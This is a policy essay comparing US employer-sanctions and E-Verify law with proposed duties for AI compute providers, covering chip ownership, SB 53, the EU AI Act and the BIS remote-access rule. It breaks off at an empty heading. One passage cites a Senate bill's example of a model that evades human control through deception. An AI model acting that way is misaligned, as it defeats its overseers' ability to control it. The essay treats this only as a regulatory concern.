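The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, converting each type of chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Chip design is also concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of total computing power, and Epoch AI attributes much of the remainder to Google's and Amazon's.

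Having five companies to police rather than 5.7 million employers is a large advantage for a compute regulator, but the 29 per cent of compute that the five do not own still amounts to nearly 6 million H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasted a hundred days, with the chips at 40 per cent of full speed, would need about 29,000 of these, or half a per cent. Most of them are not together in one data centre and available to rent, but a scheme that covered only the five companies would still leave plenty of room for a run outside it.

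Ownership may also be spreading. In the quarter that Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026, it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres) and $47.5 billion to other AI clouds, industry and enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the other buyers had grown by 195 per cent in a year and total data-centre sales by 110 per cent, which implies that the other buyers' share rose from about 31 to 44 per cent. The shift in total compute is probably smaller, because Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. But it would be safer for a law to cover any company that controls more than a certain amount of compute than to list today's largest owners by name. Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius already receive Nvidia's latest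 systems at the same time as Google and Microsoft.

Compute can also pass through more than one provider before it reaches the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. Microsoft then knows who the customer is, but the owner of the building knows only Microsoft. The same problem arose in hiring law with labour contractors, and a compute law would have to settle which company must keep the customer's file.

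### Why not regulate developers directly?

Gatekeepers are most useful when violators are numerous and hard to find. According to Zittrain, this is why governments turned to them online. In 1997 Congress made it easier to prosecute individuals who shared copyrighted works over the internet, but infringement did not fall back to its earlier level, partly because nobody funded the extra prosecutions. Unauthorised workers are similarly numerous and hard to find.

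Frontier developers are neither. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five, which its researchers believe are the ones with the most compute:

| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
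| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

A regulator could quickly write to all five. The number may fall further. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) reports a forecast that these two developers will outbid everyone else for computing power because they can earn more from it.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) puts the burden of proof on those who want to make gatekeepers liable. It argues that gatekeeper liability supplements the direct liability of wrongdoers and is justified only if the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to show. Anyone who wants to police compute providers therefore has to explain what this would add to the rules that already apply, or soon will, to AI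 developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

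The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers, which the Act calls "providers", since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

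The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). This agreement covers all five developers in the table, directly or through a parent company. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which rent out much of the compute, are not among the six.

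*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares three major proposals before Congress, none of them law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models do to others.

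That much direct regulation weakens the case for copying the 1986 Act. Congress made employers liable for unauthorised hiring partly because it thought criminal penalties for workers would not work. That reason does not apply to AI developers such as OpenAI or Google. They decide what to train and how carefully to test it, and they should be held responsible for those decisions.

### What providers can add

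One weakness of direct rules is that the regulator learns most of what it knows from the developer. Under both SB 53 and the AI Act, the duties depend on how much compute went into a model, and the developer calculates that figure. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may not be reliable as companies' incentives to obscure the results grow. They propose duties for compute providers to complement the regulation of developers, not replace it.

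Providers could also help governments discover training runs that nobody has declared. The five developers are well known because they sell products and talk to the press. A sixth that did neither would still be subject to SB 53 if it crossed the threshold, but California would not know whom to contact. There is enough compute outside the five for this to be possible. The estimates in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* says only that the five developers' share is probably under half. Most of the rest runs other things, such as advertising systems and cloud services for ordinary businesses. A government could ask the companies that own the chips which customers had used tens of thousands at once, which would be far more practical than asking every business in the world whether it was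 secretly training a frontier model.

Providers could also corroborate the runs that developers do declare. This seems useful because public estimates of developers' compute are imprecise. Epoch AI works from power figures, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and its 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind in December 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. For Anthropic, which rents its compute, the range is 0.8 to 1.7 million. Amazon and Google must know far more exactly what they supplied to Anthropic, because they billed for it.

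Tax collectors have found that people are less likely to misreport a transaction when there are two independent records of it. Kleven and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chile's government threatened randomly chosen firms with an audit. The threat had much less effect on sales that both the buyer and the seller had to report, apparently because firms were already reporting those honestly. Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which cloud providers and developers would both report training compute. A developer that understated the compute used in a training run would then need its provider to understate it too.

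The tax research also found that taxpayers in Ecuador whose revenue the government could verify made offsetting changes to items it could not. A developer could similarly declare its total compute correctly but describe training as research. That would be hard to dispute from a bill alone, because most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Provider records would also not address dangerous models below the threshold, the gap that Kaplan's disclosure pointed to.

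These benefits justify requiring providers to keep records and report very large jobs, but not making them liable for whatever their customers train. Providers already hold most of the data, and the reporting and record-keeping duty would affect few customers. A provider liable for a model it cannot inspect, however, can protect itself only by refusing customers or reading their code, and reading their code would destroy the confidentiality its business depends on.

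Under approval rules such as those in the MONITOR Act, a provider that hosts a finished model could ask to see the approval, much as an employer asks to see a work permit, and would not have to judge the model's safety itself. But the approval would concern release, so a developer that trained a model and kept it for internal use would have no reason to show the provider anything.

### When the provider is the developer

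Google, Meta and SpaceX each own chips and train models on them. The employer analogy fails here because the gatekeeper would be policing itself. Under Kraakman's test, a gatekeeper is reliable if it will prevent misconduct regardless of what the wrongdoer wants. A company cannot meet that test when it is also the wrongdoer, because it has the same interests in both roles.

A rule addressed to firms that rent out compute would affect the three companies differently. It would miss Meta's data centres, because Meta has no cloud business. Google, a large cloud company, would have to keep files on its customers, but not necessarily on Google DeepMind. SpaceX took over the AI developer xAI, which already owned most of its compute, and now rents some capacity to Anthropic and Google. More developers may come to own their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown interest in doing so, and Anthropic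 planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover in-house compute as well, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its usage internal. Google would then have to record DeepMind's usage in the same form as Anthropic's, which would give inspectors a record of how its compute is split. That split is not obvious from outside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that a large part of Google's compute is not available to DeepMind, because Google rents it out or needs it for other purposes. But Google would still be reporting on itself, as SB 53 and the AI Act already require developers to do, and inspectors would have no second, independent record to compare with its report.

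Nvidia knows how many chips it has delivered to Meta, and a regulator could compare that number with the compute Meta declares. The comparison would show how much Meta could train, but not what it actually trained. Nvidia's records would be of limited use for Google, because chips of Google's own design provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents.

Employees are a better substitute. The argument about large firms applies well here, because people who work on a frontier model at Google know both what the model is and roughly how much compute it took, whereas the staff of an outside cloud company would usually know only the compute. SB 53's protection for employees who speak up may therefore do more good at Google and Meta than any duty modelled on hiring law. But its effect depends on employees being willing to risk well-paid careers, and a company can restrict who has all the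 information.

Outside auditors could also help. Kraakman's 1986 article was mainly about similar professionals, the lawyers and accountants who can refuse to assist a dishonest client. Google, Meta and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors under the Accord, but each company will choose its own auditor, and the Accord is voluntary. An accountant has power over a listed company because the company needs a signed audit to satisfy the law and its investors. An AI auditor would have similar power only if a developer needed a signed audit to train or release a model.

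A different conflict arises when one developer rents compute to another. Google and SpaceX both supply Anthropic with compute and compete with it. If the law made such a provider judge when to cut off a customer, the provider could be harsh to hurt a rival or lenient to keep the rent. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article about large firms that regulators enlist to police others, warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The article is not about AI, but its warning applies especially to a company enforcing rules against its own competitors. It would be safer for Google to send Anthropic's usage figures to a regulator, which could then decide whether to order a shutdown.

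## Writing the legal duty and the standard of knowledge

The 1986 Act makes it an offence to *knowingly* hire or keep an unauthorised worker. Because the offence requires knowledge, American Apparel had arguably done what Congress required, whereas it could otherwise have broken the law some 1,500 times.

Any law that polices gatekeepers has to specify how much a firm must know before it is at fault. If knowledge is irrelevant, a firm is penalised for accepting forgeries it could not have spotted, and it will protect itself by turning away anyone who looks risky. Firms are safest not checking at all if the law counts only actual knowledge. Hiring law and the new US rule on remote access to AI chips both set standards between these extremes, but the two standards differ.

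### What an employer has to know

Under the immigration regulations, an employer's knowledge includes both what it actually knows and what it would have found out by taking reasonable care, given the facts it had. Lawyers call the second kind constructive knowledge. Examples in the regulations include an employer that never filled in the I-9 and one whose files contain an application showing that the worker still needs a permit. The regulations also forbid inferring an employer's knowledge from a worker's foreign appearance or accent.

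Courts have mostly required little of employers until the government intervenes, although a duty of reasonable care could require much more. In *Mester Manufacturing v. INS* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a furniture maker that had kept workers on after immigration officers warned it about their green cards. In *New El Rey Sausage v. INS* (1991), the same court held that a company that had received a similar warning did not do enough by asking the workers whether their papers were good and taking their word for it.

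In *Collins Foods v. INS* (1991), however, the same court ruled for the employer. A Sizzler restaurant in Phoenix had offered a man a job over the phone before seeing any papers, then accepted a false Social Security card without comparing its back with the picture in the government's handbook. The government argued that a careful employer would have noticed the card was false. The court disagreed and said judges should apply constructive knowledge "sparingly", because Congress had deliberately kept the employer's check light and had worried that nervous employers would discriminate.

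In *Aramark v. SEIU* (2008), the employer argued for a broad reading of constructive knowledge. Aramark had received letters from the Social Security Administration about workers whose names and Social Security numbers did not match. It gave those workers at a Los Angeles arena three days to start resolving the problem, and dismissed 33 who missed the deadline. When an arbitrator ordered it to take them back, Aramark argued that keeping them would have been a crime because it now had constructive knowledge that they were unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit sided with the workers, because a mismatch can come from a typing error or a change of name, and missing a three-day deadline is weak evidence that someone is unauthorised.

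So an employer usually counts as knowing that a worker is unauthorised from the day the government names that worker. The employer gets the benefit of most doubts until then and hardly any afterwards.

### Correct paperwork, unauthorised workforce

Suppose an unauthorised worker applies for a sewing job with good forgeries of a driver's licence and a Social Security card in the name of a real citizen. The personnel manager looks at the cards, copies the details onto the I-9, signs it and files it. The manager has fully complied with the law, because the documents only have to appear reasonably genuine on their face. A firm could hire five hundred unauthorised workers this way and have a correctly completed form for each of them.

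The Act also gives a firm a defence against a charge of knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker if it can show that it followed the I-9 procedure in good faith. The defence fails if the check was a sham, for instance because the manager knew the documents were false. It covers only hiring, so it does not protect a firm that later learns a worker is unauthorised and keeps employing them.

Federal law gives a manager with a vague suspicion a reason not to pursue it. It forbids employers to demand extra papers, or to refuse papers that look genuine, with the intent to discriminate. An employer that questions only its Spanish-speaking applicants could easily face a discrimination claim. It could use E-Verify for every new hire instead, but E-Verify also has trouble detecting borrowed identities.

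Prosecutors therefore have to prove what a particular person believed about particular workers, when the firm's files are full of evidence that it believed they were authorised. The best witnesses are often the workers, whom the government may be about to deport. A large company can also argue that its managers acted alone. Tyson Foods argued this after prosecutors charged it with conspiring to smuggle unauthorised workers to its poultry plants, and in 2003 a jury in Tennessee acquitted the company and three managers.

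The Postville slaughterhouse case is weaker evidence of the difficulty. Prosecutors dropped the immigration charges against the company's chief executive, Sholom Rubashkin, but only after a jury had convicted him of financial fraud, so they may no longer have needed the immigration charges. In Bellingham, where the two directors pleaded guilty, the government had let workers stay in the country while it built the case.

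### Renting chips under export law

The US rules for compute that most resemble the law on hiring unauthorised workers are in the export controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These controls require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, but for years they did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country.

An export takes place when an item leaves the country, but a cloud customer receives only the results of a computation. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without any export, provided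 that the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

That position made sense when the cloud mostly hosted websites and company databases, but it now leaves out a lot of AI computing. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent.

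The same uncertainty affects AI models. The Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter applied to sending or taking a model out of the country. IAPS thinks it is unclear whether this covers a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server. Anthropic shut off access anyway, so it presumably read the letter broadly.

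### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the matter by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but it is still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. On 3 December the committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China for inclusion in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support may help the remote access bill, although the announcement did not mention it by name.

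The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* is broad, but it would not ban anything by itself. It would let BIS control any foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Grammatically, those words describe the foreign customer's access, which is odd because the provider most needs to know how careful to be. Other clauses extend the penalties to anyone who provides access, but do not specify whether a negligent provider is at fault. BIS would probably have to settle that by regulation. The bill expressly leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged, and export crimes require wilful conduct.

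Four senators, two from each party, introduced a narrower version in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only "foreign persons of concern", chiefly governments and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The use must have "demonstrated" a serious risk, not just be capable of posing one, and the new powers would expire after ten years. The bill also covers only infrastructure services, meaning the rental of more or less raw computing power. IAPS objects that a customer could avoid the rules by training its model on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs more of the software. The House version covers managed platforms, but it appears to cover ordinary online software too.

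### The BIS rule, clause by clause

BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November. "Interim final" means it is already binding while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips.

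The main clause covers anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that will give certain companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

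This clause regulates the chip rather than the rental, which is probably how BIS made it consistent with its old opinions. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. The provider needs a licence because of what it does with American hardware. Although the clause covers data centres "wherever located", it does not seem to reach a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate that rental as well.

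BIS's regulations have long defined "knowledge" as including awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness if a firm consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" and lists warning signs they must resolve before going ahead. Without such signs, exporters could generally take a customer's word, but under the new rule, data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places.

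The rule counts a volume of compute as significant if its total processing performance (TPP) is above 12,000,000. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operations it performs. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than in a frontier cluster. Because TPP measures capacity, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips or how many FLOP it uses in total.

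A provider cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the total also includes chips across linked data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites roughly this way. The firm advises them to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

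The headquarters test comes from the existing controls on chip sales. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even if it operates outside China. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this. The new rule applies the same test to companies that rent access to chips. A Singaporean start-up with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese, even if its engineers are in Singapore. A start-up with a large Chinese shareholder but no Chinese parent may not count, although the provider should still find the shareholder through due diligence.

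The rule also covers changes of use after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys chips to serve European banks and two years later rents a thousand of them to a Chinese developer. The seller did not know about this at the time of the sale, so the main clause does not cover the sale. But the export regulations count a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip, so the data centre's owner or operator would need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to a firm that had no part in the original purchase.

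A data centre that was already providing this much compute to such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean trouble buying more chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, understandably, since BIS had said for years that its regulations did not cover cloud services. Congress was gentler in 1986, exempting workers whom a firm already employed when the Act became law.

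Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows its users, are exempt. BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. To rely on the exemption, a provider would need to know what its customer is computing, which is harder to establish than where the customer has its headquarters. There is no exemption for foreign-made servers that contain only a small share of American technology.

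### The two standards side by side

| | Hiring law | BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must know | The worker has no permission to work | The chips will serve a company from a listed place, above the threshold |
| Who must know it | The employer | The party exporting or transferring the chips, including a data centre that changes their use |
| When | At hiring and throughout the job | At each export or transfer |
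| What counts, short of certainty | Whatever reasonable care would have revealed | Awareness of a high probability |
| Papers that satisfy the check | Documents that reasonably appear genuine | None specified |

Hiring law defines knowledge more strictly than BIS does, because an employer that was merely careless can count as knowing. In practice, the document rule removes much of that strictness, since an employer that has seen two plausible documents has usually been careful enough. The BIS definition requires more awareness, but no set of documents allows a compute provider to stop asking questions.

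The Supreme Court set out the general test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A personnel manager who accepts a convincing card, with no particular reason to doubt it, falls well short of this test. By contrast, suppose a cloud customer has flawless Singaporean registration papers, but a company in Beijing pays its bills and its engineers only call during Beijing office hours. A provider that files the papers and avoids asking who owns the customer would come close to meeting the test, if not meet it, and the papers would not protect the provider from liability.

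A compute provider can also question its customers more freely than an employer can question job applicants. Requiring every large business customer to disclose its owners is normal commercial practice and, unlike demanding extra papers from a Latino job applicant, is unlikely to look like discrimination. The Ninth Circuit kept constructive knowledge narrow because of the risk of discrimination. That reason has less force for compute, so a legislature could reasonably expect providers to investigate more than employers.

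The employer cases also suggest using official notices. BIS can already send a company an "is informed" letter, like the one it sent Anthropic, saying that a particular transaction needs a licence. If such a letter named a suspicious customer, the provider could hardly claim ignorance afterwards. But the letters would help only with customers the government had already identified, and one reason to involve providers is to find customers it doesn't know about.

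It is unclear how strict the BIS standard will be, because the rule is only weeks old. The courts might narrow "robust due diligence" as they narrowed "reasonable care" for employers over many years of cases, particularly if BIS tries to punish a provider that asked sensible questions and received convincing false answers.

### No safety condition

The BIS rule restricts who may use compute but sets no safety conditions on training runs. An American or French developer can rent a hundred thousand chips abroad and train a model without testing it, and this clause would not require the provider to act. A Chinese university would need a licence to use even a thousand chips for harmless climate research. BIS worries about what advanced models could do, including helping to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, but its remedy is to keep compute away from certain companies. It could perhaps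 attach safety conditions to individual licences.

The Senate bill comes a little closer, because its examples of serious risk include training a model that evades human control through deception, a central worry in AI safety. But the bill would cover such a model only if a foreign person of concern trained it, so an American developer could train the same model on the same chips without being covered.

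The rule shows that lawyers can write a duty for compute providers with a threshold, a knowledge test and a provision for customers who change their plans. This was feasible partly because a provider can establish most of the relevant facts without reading its customer's code. It can look up a parent company and count chips. It has no similar way to establish that a training run is safe, so the rule is not evidence that a provider duty could enforce safety standards.

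A safety duty would need to rest on a fact that a provider could check as easily as where a customer is headquartered, such as whether the customer has a government permit for large training runs. The law could then forbid a provider from supplying more than a set amount of compute to a customer that it knows, or would know with reasonable care, has no permit. Unlike an employer looking at a worker's card, the provider could confirm the permit with the agency that issued it. However, the duty could be no more effective than the tests used to grant the permit.

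## Checking identities of workers and of cloud customers

A provider that confirms a permit with the issuing agency must still check that its customer is the company named on the permit. Employers have the same problem with workers. Many now use E-Verify, which compares an employee's details with government records, but a match does not prove that the details belong to that employee.

### How E-Verify works

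U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs E-Verify with the Social Security Administration. Most private employers can choose whether to use it, though some federal contractors must, and 21 states require it of certain employers. About a fifth of American employers take part, and they ran some 43.5 million checks in the 2024 fiscal year, according to WIND AM's *What is E-Verify, which is used to vet employment eligibility?*

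*Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), written by the research firm Westat for the Department of Homeland Security, describes how E-Verify checks a new employee. The employer enters the employee's name, date of birth, Social Security number and claimed citizenship status from Form I-9, and E-Verify compares them with Social Security records. If the employee claims to be a citizen and everything matches, the employer gets an approval within seconds. For a non-citizen, E-Verify also checks immigration records. If the employee showed a green card or a work permit, the employer also compares the photo on the card with the one the government has on file, which E-Verify displays.

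If the details do not match, the system prompts the employer to check for typing errors, and for non-citizens an official searches further records. If the details still do not match, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation" and must tell the employee, who can contest it with the relevant agency. An employee who does not contest it in time, or who contests it and loses, gets a final nonconfirmation, and the employer is supposed to dismiss them.

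An invented Social Security number fails E-Verify's first step because no record has that number with that name and date of birth. A real citizen's details pass even when someone else uses them, because they match the records. In 2008 the system had photos only for green cards and work permits, so someone posing as a citizen could skip the photo step by showing a driver's licence and a Social Security card. USCIS has since added US passports, but employees still choose which documents to show. Employers also have to compare the photos by eye, a weakness that the DHS Office of Inspector General criticised in *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021).

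Workers have adapted to E-Verify. Amy Peck, an immigration lawyer, told the Flatwater Free Press for its article *‘Unintended consequence’* that before E-Verify an employee might simply make up a number. She thinks identity borrowing rises as more employers use the system.

### The estimate that half get through

Westat estimated that E-Verify wrongly cleared about 54 per cent of the unauthorised workers whose details employers submitted. It could not count these errors directly because nobody knew each worker's true status. Instead, it used its own findings, official statistics and the views of immigration experts to model how many of the 1.7 million cases from April to June 2008 involved unauthorised workers, and arrived at 6.2 per cent. Under other plausible assumptions, the share of unauthorised workers wrongly cleared ranged from 37 to 64 per cent.

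Westat also found that E-Verify was right in about 96 per cent of cases. But a system that approved everybody would have been right in about 94 per cent, because that was the share of workers with permission to work.

CBS News reported that the department, in its summary of the findings, argued that E-Verify was still much more effective than paper forms alone. This is probably true, because E-Verify at least catches invented numbers, but it is a modest defence of a system that some politicians wanted to make compulsory.

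The later figures do not settle whether E-Verify has improved. Westat's follow-up study, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, examined how often a final nonconfirmation was correct. Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) warns against comparing that rate with the 2009 estimates. A system could be right nearly every time it rejects someone and still let most unauthorised workers through. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long opposed the programme, estimated in 2019 that E-Verify had caught only 16 per cent of unauthorised hires in the 2018 fiscal year. That figure depends on a guess about how many unauthorised workers there were.

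The share of cases that E-Verify cleared without asking the worker to do anything rose from 96.4 per cent in spring 2008 to 98.3 per cent in fiscal 2024. The rise may reflect more accurate government records, fewer unauthorised workers applying to firms that use the system, or workers getting better at borrowing identities.

### Glenn Valley Foods

On 10 June 2025 federal agents raided Glenn Valley Foods, a meatpacking plant in Omaha with about 140 workers. The owner, Gary Rohwer, said the company had used E-Verify for years, as the government had told it to. Agents told the company's executives that the system was "broken" and "flawed", according to *Omaha food plant owner who lost half his workforce in ICE raids* (Beck, 2025). The next day the plant was running at about 30 per cent of capacity.

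ICE had collected the plant's I-9 forms in February, the company's president told Flatwater Free Press. *Take Back America Task Force Operation in South Omaha* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nebraska, 2025) reports that the audit found workers using the identities of US citizens, some of whom had already complained. Agents found about 76 people at the plant who were in the country unlawfully, and ICE counted more than 100 victims of identity theft. The audit therefore caught identity theft that E-Verify had missed, probably with help from the complaints, but only after the workers had been on the payroll for some time.

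E-Verify is also little use if the person doing the hiring is willing to accept false papers. Arizona has required all employers to use E-Verify since 2008. *E-Verify flaws exposed in ICE raid at Phoenix sports grill* (Gonzalez and Ruelas, 2026) reports that a kitchen manager at Zipps Sports Grill, a chain in the Phoenix area, admitted overseeing the hiring of mostly unauthorised workers with fraudulent documents at its 14 restaurants.

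The federal government is still pressing firms to use E-Verify. *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* (Betz and Mizell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 contractors, with more than $53 billion of government business between them, for possible compliance gaps. This may well catch contractors that skip the check, but it will not help a firm that runs every check and gets the wrong answer, as Glenn Valley apparently did.

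### What the check costs lawful workers

E-Verify also flags people who have every right to work. Westat measured how often this happened among workers whom the system eventually cleared:

| Group, April to June 2008 | Wrongly flagged at first |
|---|---|
| Born in the United States | 0.1% |
| Naturalised citizens | 3.2% |
| Permanent residents | 1.0% |
| Other authorised non-citizens | 5.3% |

Naturalised citizens were wrongly flagged more often than permanent residents, largely because government records often still listed them as foreigners. The overall rate of wrongful flags was 0.5 per cent, and Westat's follow-up put it at 0.3 per cent. If the lower rate still holds, 43.5 million checks would wrongly flag roughly 130,000 people a year.

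Many workers whom E-Verify wrongly flags can correct the record easily. But of 161 flagged workers who discussed their treatment with Westat, 59 said that their employer had delayed their start or training, withheld pay or penalised them in some other way while they contested the result. Some employers also ran the check before hiring, which the rules forbid. An applicant wrongly flagged at that stage may never learn why the employer rejected them.

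### The 1990 discrimination survey

Employers can also avoid the trouble of checking by turning away anyone who seems foreign. Congress worried about this in 1986, so the Act banned discrimination by national origin or citizenship status at firms with four or more employees. Congress also required the General Accounting Office (GAO), its audit agency, to report three times on whether employer sanctions were causing discrimination. If the third report found a widespread pattern of discrimination, Congress could use a fast-track procedure to repeal the sanctions.

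GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990) found such a pattern. GAO had sent questionnaires to a random sample of 9,491 employers, grouped by region and by how many Hispanic and Asian people their industries employed. About a third had closed, had no staff or did their hiring elsewhere. Of the other 6,317, 69 per cent sent back usable answers. The survey was anonymous and never used the word "discrimination". It asked about specific practices that employers had begun because of the Act, or that only made sense under it. GAO scaled the answers up to 4.6 million employers:

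| Practice | Employers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked papers only if a person looked or sounded foreign | 346,000 | 8% |
| Rejected applicants suspected because of appearance or accent | 227,000 | 5% |
| Either of the above | 461,000 | 10% |
| Others that hired only the US-born or refused people with temporary permits | 430,000 | 9% |
| Any of these practices | 891,000 | 19% |

GAO also sent pairs of young men with matched qualifications to apply for jobs with 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego. In each pair, one man was Hispanic and looked and sounded foreign, and the other was an Anglo with no foreign accent. The Anglos received 52 per cent more job offers.

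The paired test is good evidence of discrimination but weak evidence of its cause, because GAO had no similar test from before the Act and no comparison group of employers outside the law. GAO admitted both problems but still judged that a substantial amount of the discrimination resulted from the Act. Two years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *500,000 Firms Held Biased Under Immigration Law*, it had declined to call its findings a pattern of discrimination because its survey did not show how many authorised workers had suffered. The 1990 survey did not show that either, but GAO assumed the number was large because the employers reporting national-origin discrimination had hired about 2.9 million people in 1988.

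An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990), however, treated the answers as admissions that sanctions had caused the discrimination. That reading is most convincing for selective checking, since there was no I-9 to apply selectively before 1986. It is less convincing for rejected applicants, because an employer that had always avoided hiring Latinos could now blame the law. Some employers may also have exaggerated in the hope of getting sanctions repealed, while others that discriminated probably lied or never replied, so the true figure could be higher or lower than GAO's.

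Congress kept the sanctions and, later in 1990, added the ban on demanding extra documents. Since 1996 the ban has covered only cases of discriminatory intent. It protects lawful workers but also makes borrowed identities harder to catch.

GAO thought that a simpler and more reliable check would reduce discrimination, and Westat later found some support for this. Most employers using E-Verify told Westat that it had not changed their willingness to hire immigrants, but 17 per cent said it had made them more willing and 2 per cent said it had made them less willing.

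### A scheme for cloud customers

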